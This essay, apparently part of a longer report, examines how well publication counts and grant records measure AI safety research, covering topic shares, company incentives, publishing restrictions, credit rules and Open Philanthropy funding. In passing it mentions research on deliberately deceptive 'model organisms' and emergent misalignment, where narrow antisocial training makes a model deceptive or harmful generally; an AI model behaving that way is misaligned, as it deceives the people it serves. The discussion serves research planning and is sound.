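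The missing papers were a problem. Conmy listed three interpretability papers the study had left out, two more that would count under a looser definition, and two blog posts he thought were as good as Anthropic's "Circuit Updates", which the study had counted. He considered the looser definition fair because the study had defined human feedback just as loosely, counting almost any paper on aligning a model after its initial training.

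Oscar Delaney replied that neither search had found most of these papers. He agreed that this was a limitation but declined to add them, because that would be ad hoc and treat the companies inconsistently. He also didn't want to judge which blog posts should count as papers, so he left that to each company. Anthropic called Circuit Updates a paper on its website, so the study included it.

Delaney's refusal to add the seven items is defensible. Adding them all would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 30% and lower that of human feedback from 39% to 36%, but only because an interpretability researcher happened to read the forum post. A robustness researcher might have found just as many gaps. If the search missed half the papers in every category, the companies published about 160 papers, but the shares are still roughly right. The shares are wrong too if it missed half of one category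 and little of another, and we can't tell from Conmy's list which happened.

The counts for small categories are the least reliable. Adding three missed papers on model organisms would move that category from ninth place to fifth. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable, because a company that calls its short research notes "papers" gets a higher count than one that calls them blog posts.

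The rule about first authors probably lowered the count too. The conference tracker lists 107 safety papers with Google DeepMind staff as authors, but its makers judged that DeepMind had led only 42 of them. They leaned towards crediting universities and non-profits, so 42 may be too low. Still, company researchers evidently contribute to many papers that others lead, and Delaney's team would have found such a paper only if the company's website linked to it.

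### Inferring unpublished work from incentives

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might not publish safety research. A result that makes a system safer can also make it more capable, and rivals could copy it. A paper about defences can help attackers, and some findings could be useful to foreign governments. Researchers may also not want to write a paper.

To adjust for this, Delaney and colleagues asked what a company would gain from working on each category, whether or not it published the results. They looked at three incentives:

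- Reputation: would the work attract customers and staff, or prevent an embarrassing incident?
- Regulation: would it help the company comply with present or future rules?
- Usefulness: would it also make the company's products better?

Training on human feedback makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content and much more helpful. The same research category also includes debate, which needs years of further research before it could improve a product, so Delaney and colleagues expect companies to concentrate on the techniques that already work. A company could therefore publish many papers in this category and still do little work on the parts that matter for systems smarter than their supervisors.

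Model organisms do badly on publicity, legal and regulatory risk, and product value. News that a company has deliberately built a deceptive model could alarm the public. The research could also give governments a reason to regulate, and if something later went wrong, it could help a court find that the company had known about the danger. The models are simpler than the company's best systems, so the findings are less likely to improve its products.

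Companies' incentives are most useful for interpreting categories with few papers. If companies also have little reason to do the work, as with model organisms, they are probably doing little of it in private. A low count is harder to interpret when they have strong reasons to do the work. Honest AI had only three papers, but a chatbot that doesn't make things up is worth a lot of money, and a company that discovered how to build one might well keep the method to itself. Delaney and colleagues think robustness is less neglected than its ten papers suggest, because companies may withhold defences that attackers could get around more easily once published.

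Companies can have strong incentives to work on a problem and still leave an important part of it to others, as with safety evaluations. Regulators increasingly want test results, so companies have good reason to develop tests, but also reason to develop ones that their own models will pass. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments and philanthropists fund independent evaluations regardless of how much testing companies do themselves.

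The analysis leaves out the values of company leaders and employees. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that all three companies started partly out of concern about large-scale AI risks, but they could not tell how such values would affect the choice between, say, unlearning and control. They also thought that profit might matter more as the stakes grew. The omission is serious because incentives poorly explain a case in their own data. Anthropic researchers pioneered model organisms, which by this analysis is about the least attractive topic for a company.

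A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post questioned two of the judgements. Delaney and colleagues assume that research on model organisms would encourage regulation, but the commenter pointed out that this depends on the results. If researchers tried to build misaligned models and found it difficult, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than people feared. The commenter also asked why control was not among the areas likely to progress slowly, since it had no papers and companies seemed to have few incentives to work on it.

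The second objection is hard to answer. Delaney and colleagues found that control offered little publicity, had no connection to any planned regulation and would make products more useful only by allowing companies to deploy systems they did not trust. They still expected companies to adopt it if outside researchers showed that it worked, because they saw no conflict with companies' interests. For model organisms, however, they treated weak incentives as a reason to expect little work. The main difference seems to be that research on model organisms could embarrass a company, while control research would just offer it little benefit.

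### How the predictions have held up

Delaney and colleagues warned that model organisms, safety by design and multi-agent safety might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, civil society or universities. They were less sure about model organisms, because Anthropic might keep working on them against its apparent interests.

Research on model organisms has since grown, partly under the name "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow antisocial task makes it deceptive or harmful much more generally. Researchers create these models on purpose, so they count as model organisms. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 17 papers and posts on the topic from that year. OpenAI contributed a paper on the internal features behind the effect, which is some evidence against the idea that fear of bad publicity would keep companies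 away from this research.

But the 17 items come from the whole field, and universities and non-profits may have produced most of them. The count also depends on how papers are labelled, and the conference tracker put only five under model organisms. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work the review covers, also found that three entries in one section of the review's list had working links but invented titles, apparently written by a language model. The figure of 17 is reliable enough to show that the topic became popular, but not to compare it closely with other topics.

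The prediction about safety by design looks more accurate. For 2025, the review lists five items on guaranteed-safe AI, which aims at systems whose outputs come with a quantitative safety guarantee, and two on "Scientist AI", a proposal for systems that model the world without pursuing goals in it. It lists 44 on sparse coding, a single technique within interpretability. The closest company work may be an OpenAI experiment from November 2025. According to the technology vendor Apolo, Gao and colleagues trained small language models with only about one in 1,000 internal connections active, which made their circuits about 16 times smaller and directly readable. These models still use deep learning, though, so Delaney and colleagues would probably have classified the work as interpretability.

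Safety by design has received outside funding. Delaney and colleagues noted that ARIA, a British government research agency, was putting £59 million into guaranteed-safe AI. Five items in 2025 is a small number for a programme of that size, although such programmes may take years to produce papers. The number may also be low because the problem is difficult, in which case a lack of company interest was not the only obstacle.

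Control research has grown the most clearly. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly framed as control research, while the Shallow Review lists 22 items for 2025. This growth fits Delaney and colleagues' expectation that the area would expand once outsiders had shown it was promising, but the count of 22 again covers the whole field.

It is much less clear what happened inside the companies. The review lists 21 research outputs from Anthropic in 2025, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. That would average about four for each of the eleven categories, too few to reveal a trend in any of the small ones. The forecast by Delaney and colleagues is also hard to refute, because it concerned what would happen without outside help. If philanthropists paid for much of the work on emergent misalignment, growth in that work would be consistent with the forecast.

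### Research on systems already in use

Delaney and colleagues looked only at research on making new systems safe. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) asked how much companies publish about the harm their systems do once people are using them. They compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. Most of the papers they studied came from OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work. It contained no Anthropic papers, so they added papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including some that Delaney's team had collected.

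They found 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. To pick out those on safety and reliability, they first searched for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing", which left roughly half of the papers. They then used a language model to filter out about two thirds of those, leaving 1,178.

The paper gives several other totals that seem to conflict, partly because it counts in two ways. A whole count gives a paper full credit however many of its authors work elsewhere. A fractional count divides the credit by author, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four adds half a paper to OpenAI's total. The other cause of confusion is a row labelled "All Generative AI", which appears to leave out the safety papers. The figures add up only on that reading:

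| Papers | Universities | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability, whole count | 795 | 383 | 1,178 |
| Other generative AI, whole count | 6,104 | 2,157 | 8,261 |
| All, whole count | 6,899 | 2,540 | 9,439 |
| Safety and reliability, fractional count | 438 | 255 | 693 |
| Other generative AI, fractional count | 3,140 | 1,272 | 4,412 |
| All, fractional count | 3,578 | 1,527 | 5,105 |

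Safety and reliability make up a somewhat larger share of published research at companies than at universities, at least under this broad definition. They account for about one in six company papers and one in eight university papers by the fractional count.

The best-known result suggests the opposite. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on eight high-stakes subjects: medicine, finance, misinformation, commercial uses such as hiring and advertising, persuasive or addictive behaviour, factual and coding errors, copyright, and disclosure. These subjects accounted for 4% of company papers (67 of 1,527) and 6% of university papers (217 of 3,578).

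These are shares of all generative AI papers, including many that are not about safety. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones were about safety. Applying the percentages for all eight subjects gives an estimate of about 110 safety papers among the 284. That would be around a sixth of all the safety papers, so safety researchers paid these subjects more attention than the 4% and 6% suggest.

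The search terms were also rather arbitrary. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so one that mentioned only doctors and patients would not have counted. "Reward hacking" was one of the terms for persuasive and addictive behaviour, although much research on reward hacking concerns training rather than users.

The gap between companies and universities varies a lot by subject. Overall, universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper. The ratio was nearly seven to one on misinformation (53 papers to 8) and about six to one on medicine (53 to 9), but almost even on factual and coding errors (28 to 24). This fits the incentives analysis, since customers notice when a chatbot gets things wrong, while the damage from misinformation mostly falls on other people. Google accounts for 63% of the company papers. Anthropic and OpenAI together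 account for about 8%, so the 4% is weak evidence about either of them.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial interests and a common belief among AI researchers that future catastrophic risks matter most. They argue that companies hold the best evidence of harm in their usage logs but have the least reason to publish it, because it could expose them to lawsuits. Delaney and colleagues make much the same argument about model organisms.

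A count of papers can't establish those motives or distinguish a company that ignores a harm from one that studies it privately. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, but they also describe moderation models and toxicity filters as standard parts of AI products, so companies must know more about these safeguards than they publish. A funder might reasonably conclude from the four papers that outsiders know too little about how well the filters work, but not that nobody is working on them.

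### Counting research posts

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a January 2026 blog post, covers a longer period but uses less information about each item. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page, which starts in 2023. The author gave one of Google's Gemini models only the titles and asked how likely each item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted an item as safety research if the model estimated that it was more likely than not to be about safety, then fitted a curve for each company to show how safety's share had changed.

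The share rose at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind. It fell steadily at Anthropic, which has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. The author thought someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rank them equally.

As with agent foundations at the conferences, a falling share doesn't necessarily mean less work. The author suggests that Anthropic's product teams may be publishing more than they used to.

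The author also warns against comparing the companies directly. DeepMind lists papers, whereas the other two post on their own blogs, and OpenAI seems to be more selective about what it posts than Anthropic is. The author considers DeepMind's list the best guide to how its researchers divide their time. In the author's view, the method's worst fault is that it gives every item equal weight, whether it is a short note or a year's work by a large team. OpenAI's curve is also based on only about six posts a year, so a few more or fewer safety posts could change its direction.

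The author would have preferred to count preprints, which would compare the companies more fairly. But that count would miss research that a company publishes only on its own website, and it would still leave out unpublished work.

### Restrictions on publishing

Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. They suggest that the company may be keeping research from competitors or may have moved staff from pure research to its Gemini products. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, and the universities had no obvious commercial reason to hold papers back. Part of the decline may come from the database, for instance if it was slow to add recent papers.

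The evidence about DeepMind is more direct. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. DeepMind responded that under the rules researchers learn early on what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to the summary in joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*.

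An embargo of this kind delays papers but doesn't necessarily suppress them. An embargoed paper finished in December 2024 would appear in June 2025, too late for Strauss and colleagues, whose data end in March. Any count of very recent company research will therefore be too low, and output will seem to have just fallen.

Other reported restrictions depend on what the research found. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that scientists told the *Financial Times* DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. This is more worrying for anyone counting safety papers, because finding weaknesses is the purpose of red-teaming and much of evaluation. If companies publish mainly the results that make them look good, the published papers will make current systems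 seem safer than they are, and counting the papers won't reveal this.

None of these accounts shows that DeepMind treats safety papers more strictly than others. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* comes closest, reporting that safety researchers its author knows at DeepMind seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish. This report is second-hand and gives no numbers.

Companies also publish safety research in the reports they release with new models, which describe how they tested the models. Strauss and colleagues left these reports out of their count, so they probably missed a good deal of work on evaluations. But the reports are not a reliable substitute for papers. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) describes complaints that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came late and contained little detail. Meta's report on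 Llama 4 had about as little. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not one of its most advanced models.

Outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps, but companies have also tried to limit what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over evaluators' publications, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended making cuts to protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). A report with passages removed still counts as one publication, even if other researchers most needed those passages.

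## What publication counts miss

Even if classifiers made no mistakes and companies published all their research, the number of papers on a problem would be an unreliable guide to how much work people had done on it. Papers differ enormously in size, and researchers have reasons unrelated to the problem for writing more or fewer of them.

### Papers of different sizes

Paper counts weigh short notes and year-long projects equally. Stein-Perlman calls counting crude because it also ignores how good the papers are and sometimes misses valuable work that isn't a paper. For instance, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, is a free set of trained interpretability tools. Other researchers can use it instead of using computing power to train their own, but it would add at most one paper to a count. Stein-Perlman nevertheless describes counting as the state of the art for valuing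 companies' safety publications, perhaps along with asking friends for their impressions.

Some papers take more work than others, but these differences partly average out when comparing topics. If the typical interpretability paper takes about as much work as the typical red-teaming paper, the ratio of their counts will roughly match the ratio of effort, however much individual papers vary. Conference papers at least have similar page limits and pass the same kind of review. Computer science papers have also grown more alike in form. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined about 438,000 computer science papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that the share with eight or more standard sections had risen from 5% to 30%.

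Papers with the same standard headings can take very different amounts of work. Running a new attack on a dozen chatbots might take a few weeks, while a study that follows a chatbot's users might take a year or more. A publication count probably exaggerates the effort that goes into topics where studies are quick to run.

### Who gets the credit

Many papers have authors at several institutions, so anyone ranking institutions needs a rule for sharing credit. Suppose a company, a non-profit and a university publish nine papers between them. The non-profit writes three alone, and the company and the university write the other six together. Each of those six papers has one author from the company and three from the university, and the company leads two of them.

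| Rule | Company | Non-profit | University | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole count: full credit to every institution | 6 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Fractional count, by author | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Fractional count, by institution | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Lead institution takes all | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

The company ties for first place under whole counting, ties with everyone if institutions split the credit for each paper equally, and comes last under the other two rules. The whole counts also add up to 15, although there are only nine papers.

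According to *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015), whole counts arguably measure participation and fractional counts measure contribution. The better choice depends on the question, but it can matter even in very large datasets. In *India's rank and global share in scientific research* (2020), India ranks fifth in the world by whole counting and third by fractional counting, because countries that collaborate more lose more when credit is shared. For the same reason, an organisation that starts collaborating more can publish more papers while its fractional count falls. Bibliometrics Quick Notes' *Fractional Counting* points out this fault and recommends always checking one count against the other.

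The conference tracker's ranking changes just as much. If only the organisation that led each paper gets credit, MATS, a training programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, ranks first with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. If every author's employer gets full credit, DeepMind ranks first with 107, ahead of OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. The tracker's rules favour MATS because a fellowship programme can count as the lead even when the paper mentions it only in the acknowledgements.

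The rule for crediting papers to institutions doesn't affect a comparison of problems, because a paper on scalable oversight counts once toward that topic whoever gets the credit. The rule does matter to a funder who wants to know whether companies already cover a topic, since a company with one author on each of ten papers may be contributing very little. In Strauss and colleagues' data, universities published 2.1 times as many safety and reliability papers as companies by the whole count, but only 1.7 times as many by the fractional count.

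### Work that appears elsewhere, or later

Conference data leave out workshop papers, preprints that no conference accepted, and posts on forums where safety researchers discuss their work. A 2026 genealogy of safety research gives some idea of how much is left out. It combines a database of 323 events since 2005, such as new organisations, grants and important papers, with yearly counts of preprints. For these counts, its author searched arXiv for phrases specific to AI safety and counted each paper once.

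| | 2021 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety preprints in the genealogy | 351 | 3,813 | 11-fold |
| Safety papers in the conference tracker | 31 | 744 | 24-fold |
| Preprints per conference paper | 11 | 5 | |

The two projects define safety differently, so the ratios are rough. But if they are close to right, the conferences accept only a minority of the field's papers, and the conference count has grown about twice as fast as the research. The rest of the growth in the conference count would come from safety research moving into mainstream venues. The tracker's makers present their data as a measure of how far safety has entered general AI research and warn against using it to judge the size of the field.

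Conference counts miss much more of the work on some topics than on others. The tracker found nine papers on control in eight years of conferences, whereas the Shallow Review lists 22 items on it for 2025 alone. Someone who looked only at conferences would think that almost nobody was working on control. Including preprints and forum posts would fix that, but it would also let in work that no reviewer has checked and make shares harder to calculate, because there is no agreed total of forum posts to divide by.

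Papers also appear well after the work behind them. ICLR 2026 took submissions in September 2025 and met the following April, so its papers describe research from 2025 or earlier. The delay is most misleading when effort changes suddenly. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on what it called superalignment, which was mostly scalable oversight, and it disbanded the team in May 2024. Two months later, the company's researchers published a paper on training a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. The team's former co-leader, Jan Leike, was among the authors. A count of OpenAI's papers that summer would have included work by a team that no longer existed. Preprints shorten the delay by several months, but only headcounts and budgets can show such a change as it happens.

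### What a fall in papers means

The number of papers on a problem may fall because researchers have solved it, given up on it, renamed it, or turned the solution into ordinary engineering. A funder would want to respond differently to each, but can't tell them apart from the count alone.

Counting papers by a topic's name can make active research look abandoned, as with reward modelling. In this method, people compare pairs of outputs from an AI system, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first system. The genealogy's last event under the name "reward modelling" is from 2017, when Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published an influential paper on the method.

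Reward modelling became the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots to be helpful. The genealogy's search for preprints on RLHF, reward models and some newer ways of learning from preferences found 25 from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. The genealogy concludes that reward modelling disappeared from safety discussions because it had succeeded.

That is true of RLHF as a technique, but less clearly true of the safety problem. Most of the 1,777 preprints are probably about making chatbots more useful, and RLHF's success has not solved scalable oversight.

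Research on agent foundations declined for a different reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had done more than anyone to establish the topic, switched from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, with the problem still unsolved. To tell such cases apart, a researcher has to search for the topic's newer names and then ask the people who left it why they left.

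### When a count becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Paper counts are an obvious candidate for this, because universities and funders have long rewarded academics for publishing. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) reports that the world's yearly output grew from about 174,000 papers in 1950 to more than 7 million in 2014. But the number of researchers also rose sharply, so the growth in papers alone is weak evidence that anyone was gaming the numbers.

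In the 1990s, the Australian government distributed research money to universities partly according to how many papers they published. By 2000, a paper in a refereed journal earned a university about A$800. Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* found that Australia's share of papers in a major index rose by 25% in a decade. The country's rank by citation impact fell from sixth among 11 rich countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993. *The Leiden Manifesto* (Hicks, Wouters and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to show how a single indicator can distort research.

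The claim that the policy made Australian papers worse is doubtful. In *Perverse effects of output-based research funding* (2017), van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom repeated the analysis with a longer run of data and rejected it. The timing also weakens Butler's argument, because the policy came in during the early 1990s and much of the fall up to 1993 probably began before it could have had an effect. The case is better evidence that paying for papers increases their number than that it lowers their quality.

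The *San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment* (DORA) is one of two well-known statements on how to use such numbers responsibly. It came out of a meeting of journal editors and publishers in December 2012, and it mainly argues against judging individual articles and scientists by the journal impact factor, roughly the average number of citations to a journal's recent papers. It asks funders to make clear that a paper's content matters much more than publication metrics, and to consider datasets and software as well as papers, which would give Gemma Scope proper credit.

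Several of the Leiden Manifesto's ten principles apply directly to counts of safety research. Numbers should support expert judgement without replacing it. Evaluators should use several indicators together and avoid false precision. They should also let the people they evaluate check the data. Conmy's list of missing DeepMind papers is the kind of correction this last principle is meant to produce.

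Both documents are mainly about judging researchers and institutions, where careers and money depend on the result. Measuring how much work a problem gets is less risky, but the measure could become a target if funders used low counts to decide where to send money. Authors could then easily relabel their work. The conference classifiers use only titles and abstracts, so a sentence or two about misaligned AI might be enough to move a paper into the safety class. The tracker's makers have followed good practice by publishing their full instructions to the model, but this also shows authors the criteria.

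### More papers per author

A rise in papers may mean only that papers have become easier to write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They built a detector that flags abstracts with the vocabulary of AI-written text, and assumed that researchers started using a language model in the month of their first flagged paper. These researchers then posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (social sciences) than similar researchers with no flagged papers.

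Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the method would find an increase even if there were none. Suppose the detector flags papers at random, each with probability *p*. A researcher who posts *n* papers in a month has at least one flagged with this probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The more papers there are, the higher the chance, so the first flagged month tends to be a busy one. The month before it contains no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be a quiet one, and the study used that month as its baseline. If a researcher's output varies randomly around an average of *μ* papers a month (in the pattern known as a Poisson distribution), the average for the quiet month is μ(1 − p). Later months go back to *μ*. The apparent increase is therefore:

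μ / [μ(1 − p)] = 1 / (1 − p)

With *p* at 30%, output seems to rise by 43%, although the researcher's habits haven't changed. Renault and colleagues also tested this on real arXiv data, replacing the detector with a rule that flagged any abstract containing a common word ("data", "paper" or "find"). They got an average increase of about 45%, slightly more than the 43% from their version of the real detector.

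Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepted that the distortion exists but argued that it doesn't explain the whole increase. In one test, they took researchers whom the detector had flagged during 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, so that the quiet month no longer mattered. Output had risen by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was. This test had no comparison group, so some of the rise could be general growth in publishing. Another test compared new users with people who had not started yet or never did. It estimated an increase of about 7%, which they consider a lower bound. They now defend the direction of the effect but not any particular size.

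The increase up to mid-2024 was therefore probably real but much smaller than the original headline figures. It may not apply to safety papers, because the study excluded the core subfields of AI. Growing teams can also raise the number of papers per author without anyone writing more, because each coauthor is credited with a whole paper. Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer science teams in Asia had been growing faster since 2022, but that most other trends in scientific papers had continued as before.

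An effect of this size can't explain the growth in safety research. If authors now write 25% more, the tracker's 744 papers from 2025 would be equivalent to 595 at the earlier rate, still almost six times the 101 from 2023. Safety's share of all papers is a more reliable measure, since the effect inflates it only if language models increase safety researchers' output more than other researchers'. But a rise of 10% or 20% in a topic's papers is no longer good evidence that anyone is putting more effort into it.

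Kusumegi and colleagues' data also end before models that reason at length or carry out research tasks became common, and they expect later effects to be much larger. The gains will probably be uneven across topics, because running automatic tests on a model is easier to hand to an AI system than research that needs months of observing people. Publication counts may therefore increasingly favour problems that can be studied with automatic tests.

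It has also become harder to judge papers' quality by skimming them. Kusumegi and colleagues found that preprints with more complex prose were more likely to reach a journal or conference if they seemed to be written by people, but less likely if they were written with AI help. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same pattern.

### Why citations are not a remedy

One fix is to give more weight to papers that other researchers cite, which can change a ranking. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford publish the most safety articles in ETO's data, but Carnegie Mellon comes first when only highly cited articles count.

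Citations measure influence, which is not the same as quality. DORA, which promotes the Declaration on Research Assessment, warns in its *Guidance on the responsible use of quantitative indicators in research assessment* (2024) that citations often take years to become a reliable signal. Well-known researchers are cited more for similar work, and a citation counts the same whether the citing paper builds on a result or refutes it.

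Weighting papers by citations would make neglected topics look even smaller, because a paper on a topic with three researchers has few people to cite it, however good it is. Bibliometricians try to correct for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for similar papers in its field. But DORA advises using such scores only for large collections, typically thousands of papers, because a few highly cited papers distort the average in smaller sets. The tracker has only 27 papers on agent foundations, far too few to use these scores.

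### What counts can still show

DORA's guidance nonetheless says that indicators are very useful for tracking the growth or decline of subfields. Many of the faults above are fairly stable from year to year, so if the method stays the same, they distort the level of a count more than its direction. They are also too small to hide the largest gaps. The tracker has 657 papers on interpretability and 5 on model organisms. Even if it missed nine out of every ten papers on model organisms, and half of its interpretability papers had nothing to do with safety, there would still be more than six times as many safety papers on interpretability.

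One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that most safety research must come from outside the leading companies, because those companies had published so few papers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, replied that counting papers "isn't going to be a good strategy". His own view was fairly similar, though. He thought research outside the companies looked competitive with theirs and had probably produced more safety progress overall.

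Greenblatt was talking about progress weighted by quality, and for that purpose his objection is hard to answer, because one excellent paper can matter more than fifty mediocre ones. The objection has much less force when the question is whether anyone is working on a problem at all, since a topic with five papers in eight years is worth investigating whatever their quality. His alternative was an expert's overall impression. He didn't list the work he had in mind, so readers who disagreed couldn't check his impression as they could check a count.

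## Following the grant money to particular problems

Grants are another public record of research effort, and unlike papers, each one comes with an amount. They also show a funder's decision long before the resulting papers appear. But it is hard to tell which problem the money went to, because funders mostly pay organisations, and most organisations work on several problems at once.

### How to build a funding analysis

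Someone who wants to know how much grant money a problem gets has five things to do:

1. Collect grants from funders' databases, tax filings and recipients' announcements.
2. Filter out the ones that don't pay for safety research.
3. Assign each remaining grant to a problem, or to a category for grants that cover several.
4. Spread multi-year grants over the years they pay for.
5. Remove money that appears twice because one funder gave it to another, which then granted it again.

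Dividing a multi-year grant between calendar years takes judgement. In September 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years for FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, according to the copy of the record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. Entering the whole sum under 2025 would show a jump in funding followed by a sharp drop, even if FAR.AI spent the money at a steady rate. If the three years began in October 2025 and spending was steady, the split would be about $2.4 million for 2025, $9.6 million each for 2026 and 2027, and $7.2 million for 2028.

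Dividing the money by problem is much harder. The record lists a larger technical research team, an internship and fellowship programme, a governance team and related costs, without an amount for any of them. FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), includes robustness, deception and formal safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) among its research topics, but doesn't divide the money by problem either.

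Adversarial robustness could therefore be getting anything from almost nothing to $9.6 million a year. If half the grant paid for research and the researchers split that half equally among the three topics, each would get $1.6 million, but both assumptions are guesses. It would be safer to report a low total that counts only the grants that pay for robustness alone, and a high total that adds every grant that might include it. The two totals may be far apart, and a single figure would hide that uncertainty.

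An analyst could also easily count FAR.AI's funding twice. The "over $30 million" in the title of its announcement came from several funders, including Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving. Adding that figure to the $28.7 million grant would give nearly $59 million, about twice what FAR.AI raised. Most of the money evidently came from Coefficient Giving, although the announcement emphasizes the diversity of its funders.

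Regranting causes the same problem on a larger scale. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* records that Open Philanthropy recommended $12 million in June 2024 for FAR.AI's own grantmaking in technical safety. Suppose FAR.AI passed $2 million of this to a university laboratory. A database with both grants would show $14 million, although only $12 million had left the original funder. Analysts usually avoid this by counting money where it reaches researchers, but that works only if the regranter publishes its grants. Otherwise they know that $12 million went to technical safety but not which problems it funded.

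Money that passes through a pooled fund can be counted twice. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. Other companies and foundations have also paid into it. An analyst can count either the contributions or the grants the fund makes with them, but not both.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for in 2024

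Thomas Barnes's *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (October 2024) followed the first three steps for Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. Barnes downloaded its grants database, kept the grants filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", set aside policy grants and sorted the rest by focus area. He spent a few hours on the analysis, judged most grants by their names alone, and warned that there were errors.

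Barnes counted $28 million in grants for technical safety in 2024. About $19 million of that (68%) went to evaluations and benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). Most of these grants came from one request for proposals on benchmarks for language models. The remaining $9 million or so went to all other work, including interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting and training new researchers.

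| Year | Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants, without evaluations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million |
| 2024 (projected) | $10.8 million |

The projection for 2024 matches $9 million scaled from ten months to twelve. On these figures, funding outside evaluations fell by 83% in two years.

Barnes also divided the grants into "direct" work, which aims to make systems safer now, and "investment", whose benefits come later. He counted interpretability, control, robustness and theory as direct work, and evaluations, forecasting and field-building (recruiting, training and connecting researchers) as investment, which received most of the money. He worried that people would learn from evaluations when dangerous systems had arrived, but that this would not stop anyone from building them.

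Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, replied to Barnes about grants missing from the data and about what evaluations are for. Open Philanthropy's annual review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, later gave evidence on both points. It reports that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. That is a practical use, but it doesn't fully answer Barnes's concern about whether anybody would act on a bad result.

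The review gives clearer evidence about missing grants. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research projects in 2024, including roughly $25 million for benchmarks of what AI agents can do. If Barnes's evaluations category matches these benchmark projects reasonably well, he found about three quarters of the money for evaluations but only a little over a third of the rest. His total was therefore too low, and he overestimated the share that went to evaluations, which was about half rather than two thirds.

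The $12 million for FAR.AI's regranting was probably one of the missing grants. That is more than the total Barnes found outside evaluations, and it would account for most of the shortfall there. Using $25 million instead of $10.8 million for 2024 reduces the decline since 2022 from 83% to 60%. The actual decline may be somewhat different if the database was also missing grants from earlier years.

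Barnes was right that the foundation was spending less on most technical research than it had two years before. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the annual review that the rate of spending had been "too slow". He blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. He also thought the foundation had been slow to notice that better AI systems were making such research more productive.

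### Why later totals are so much higher

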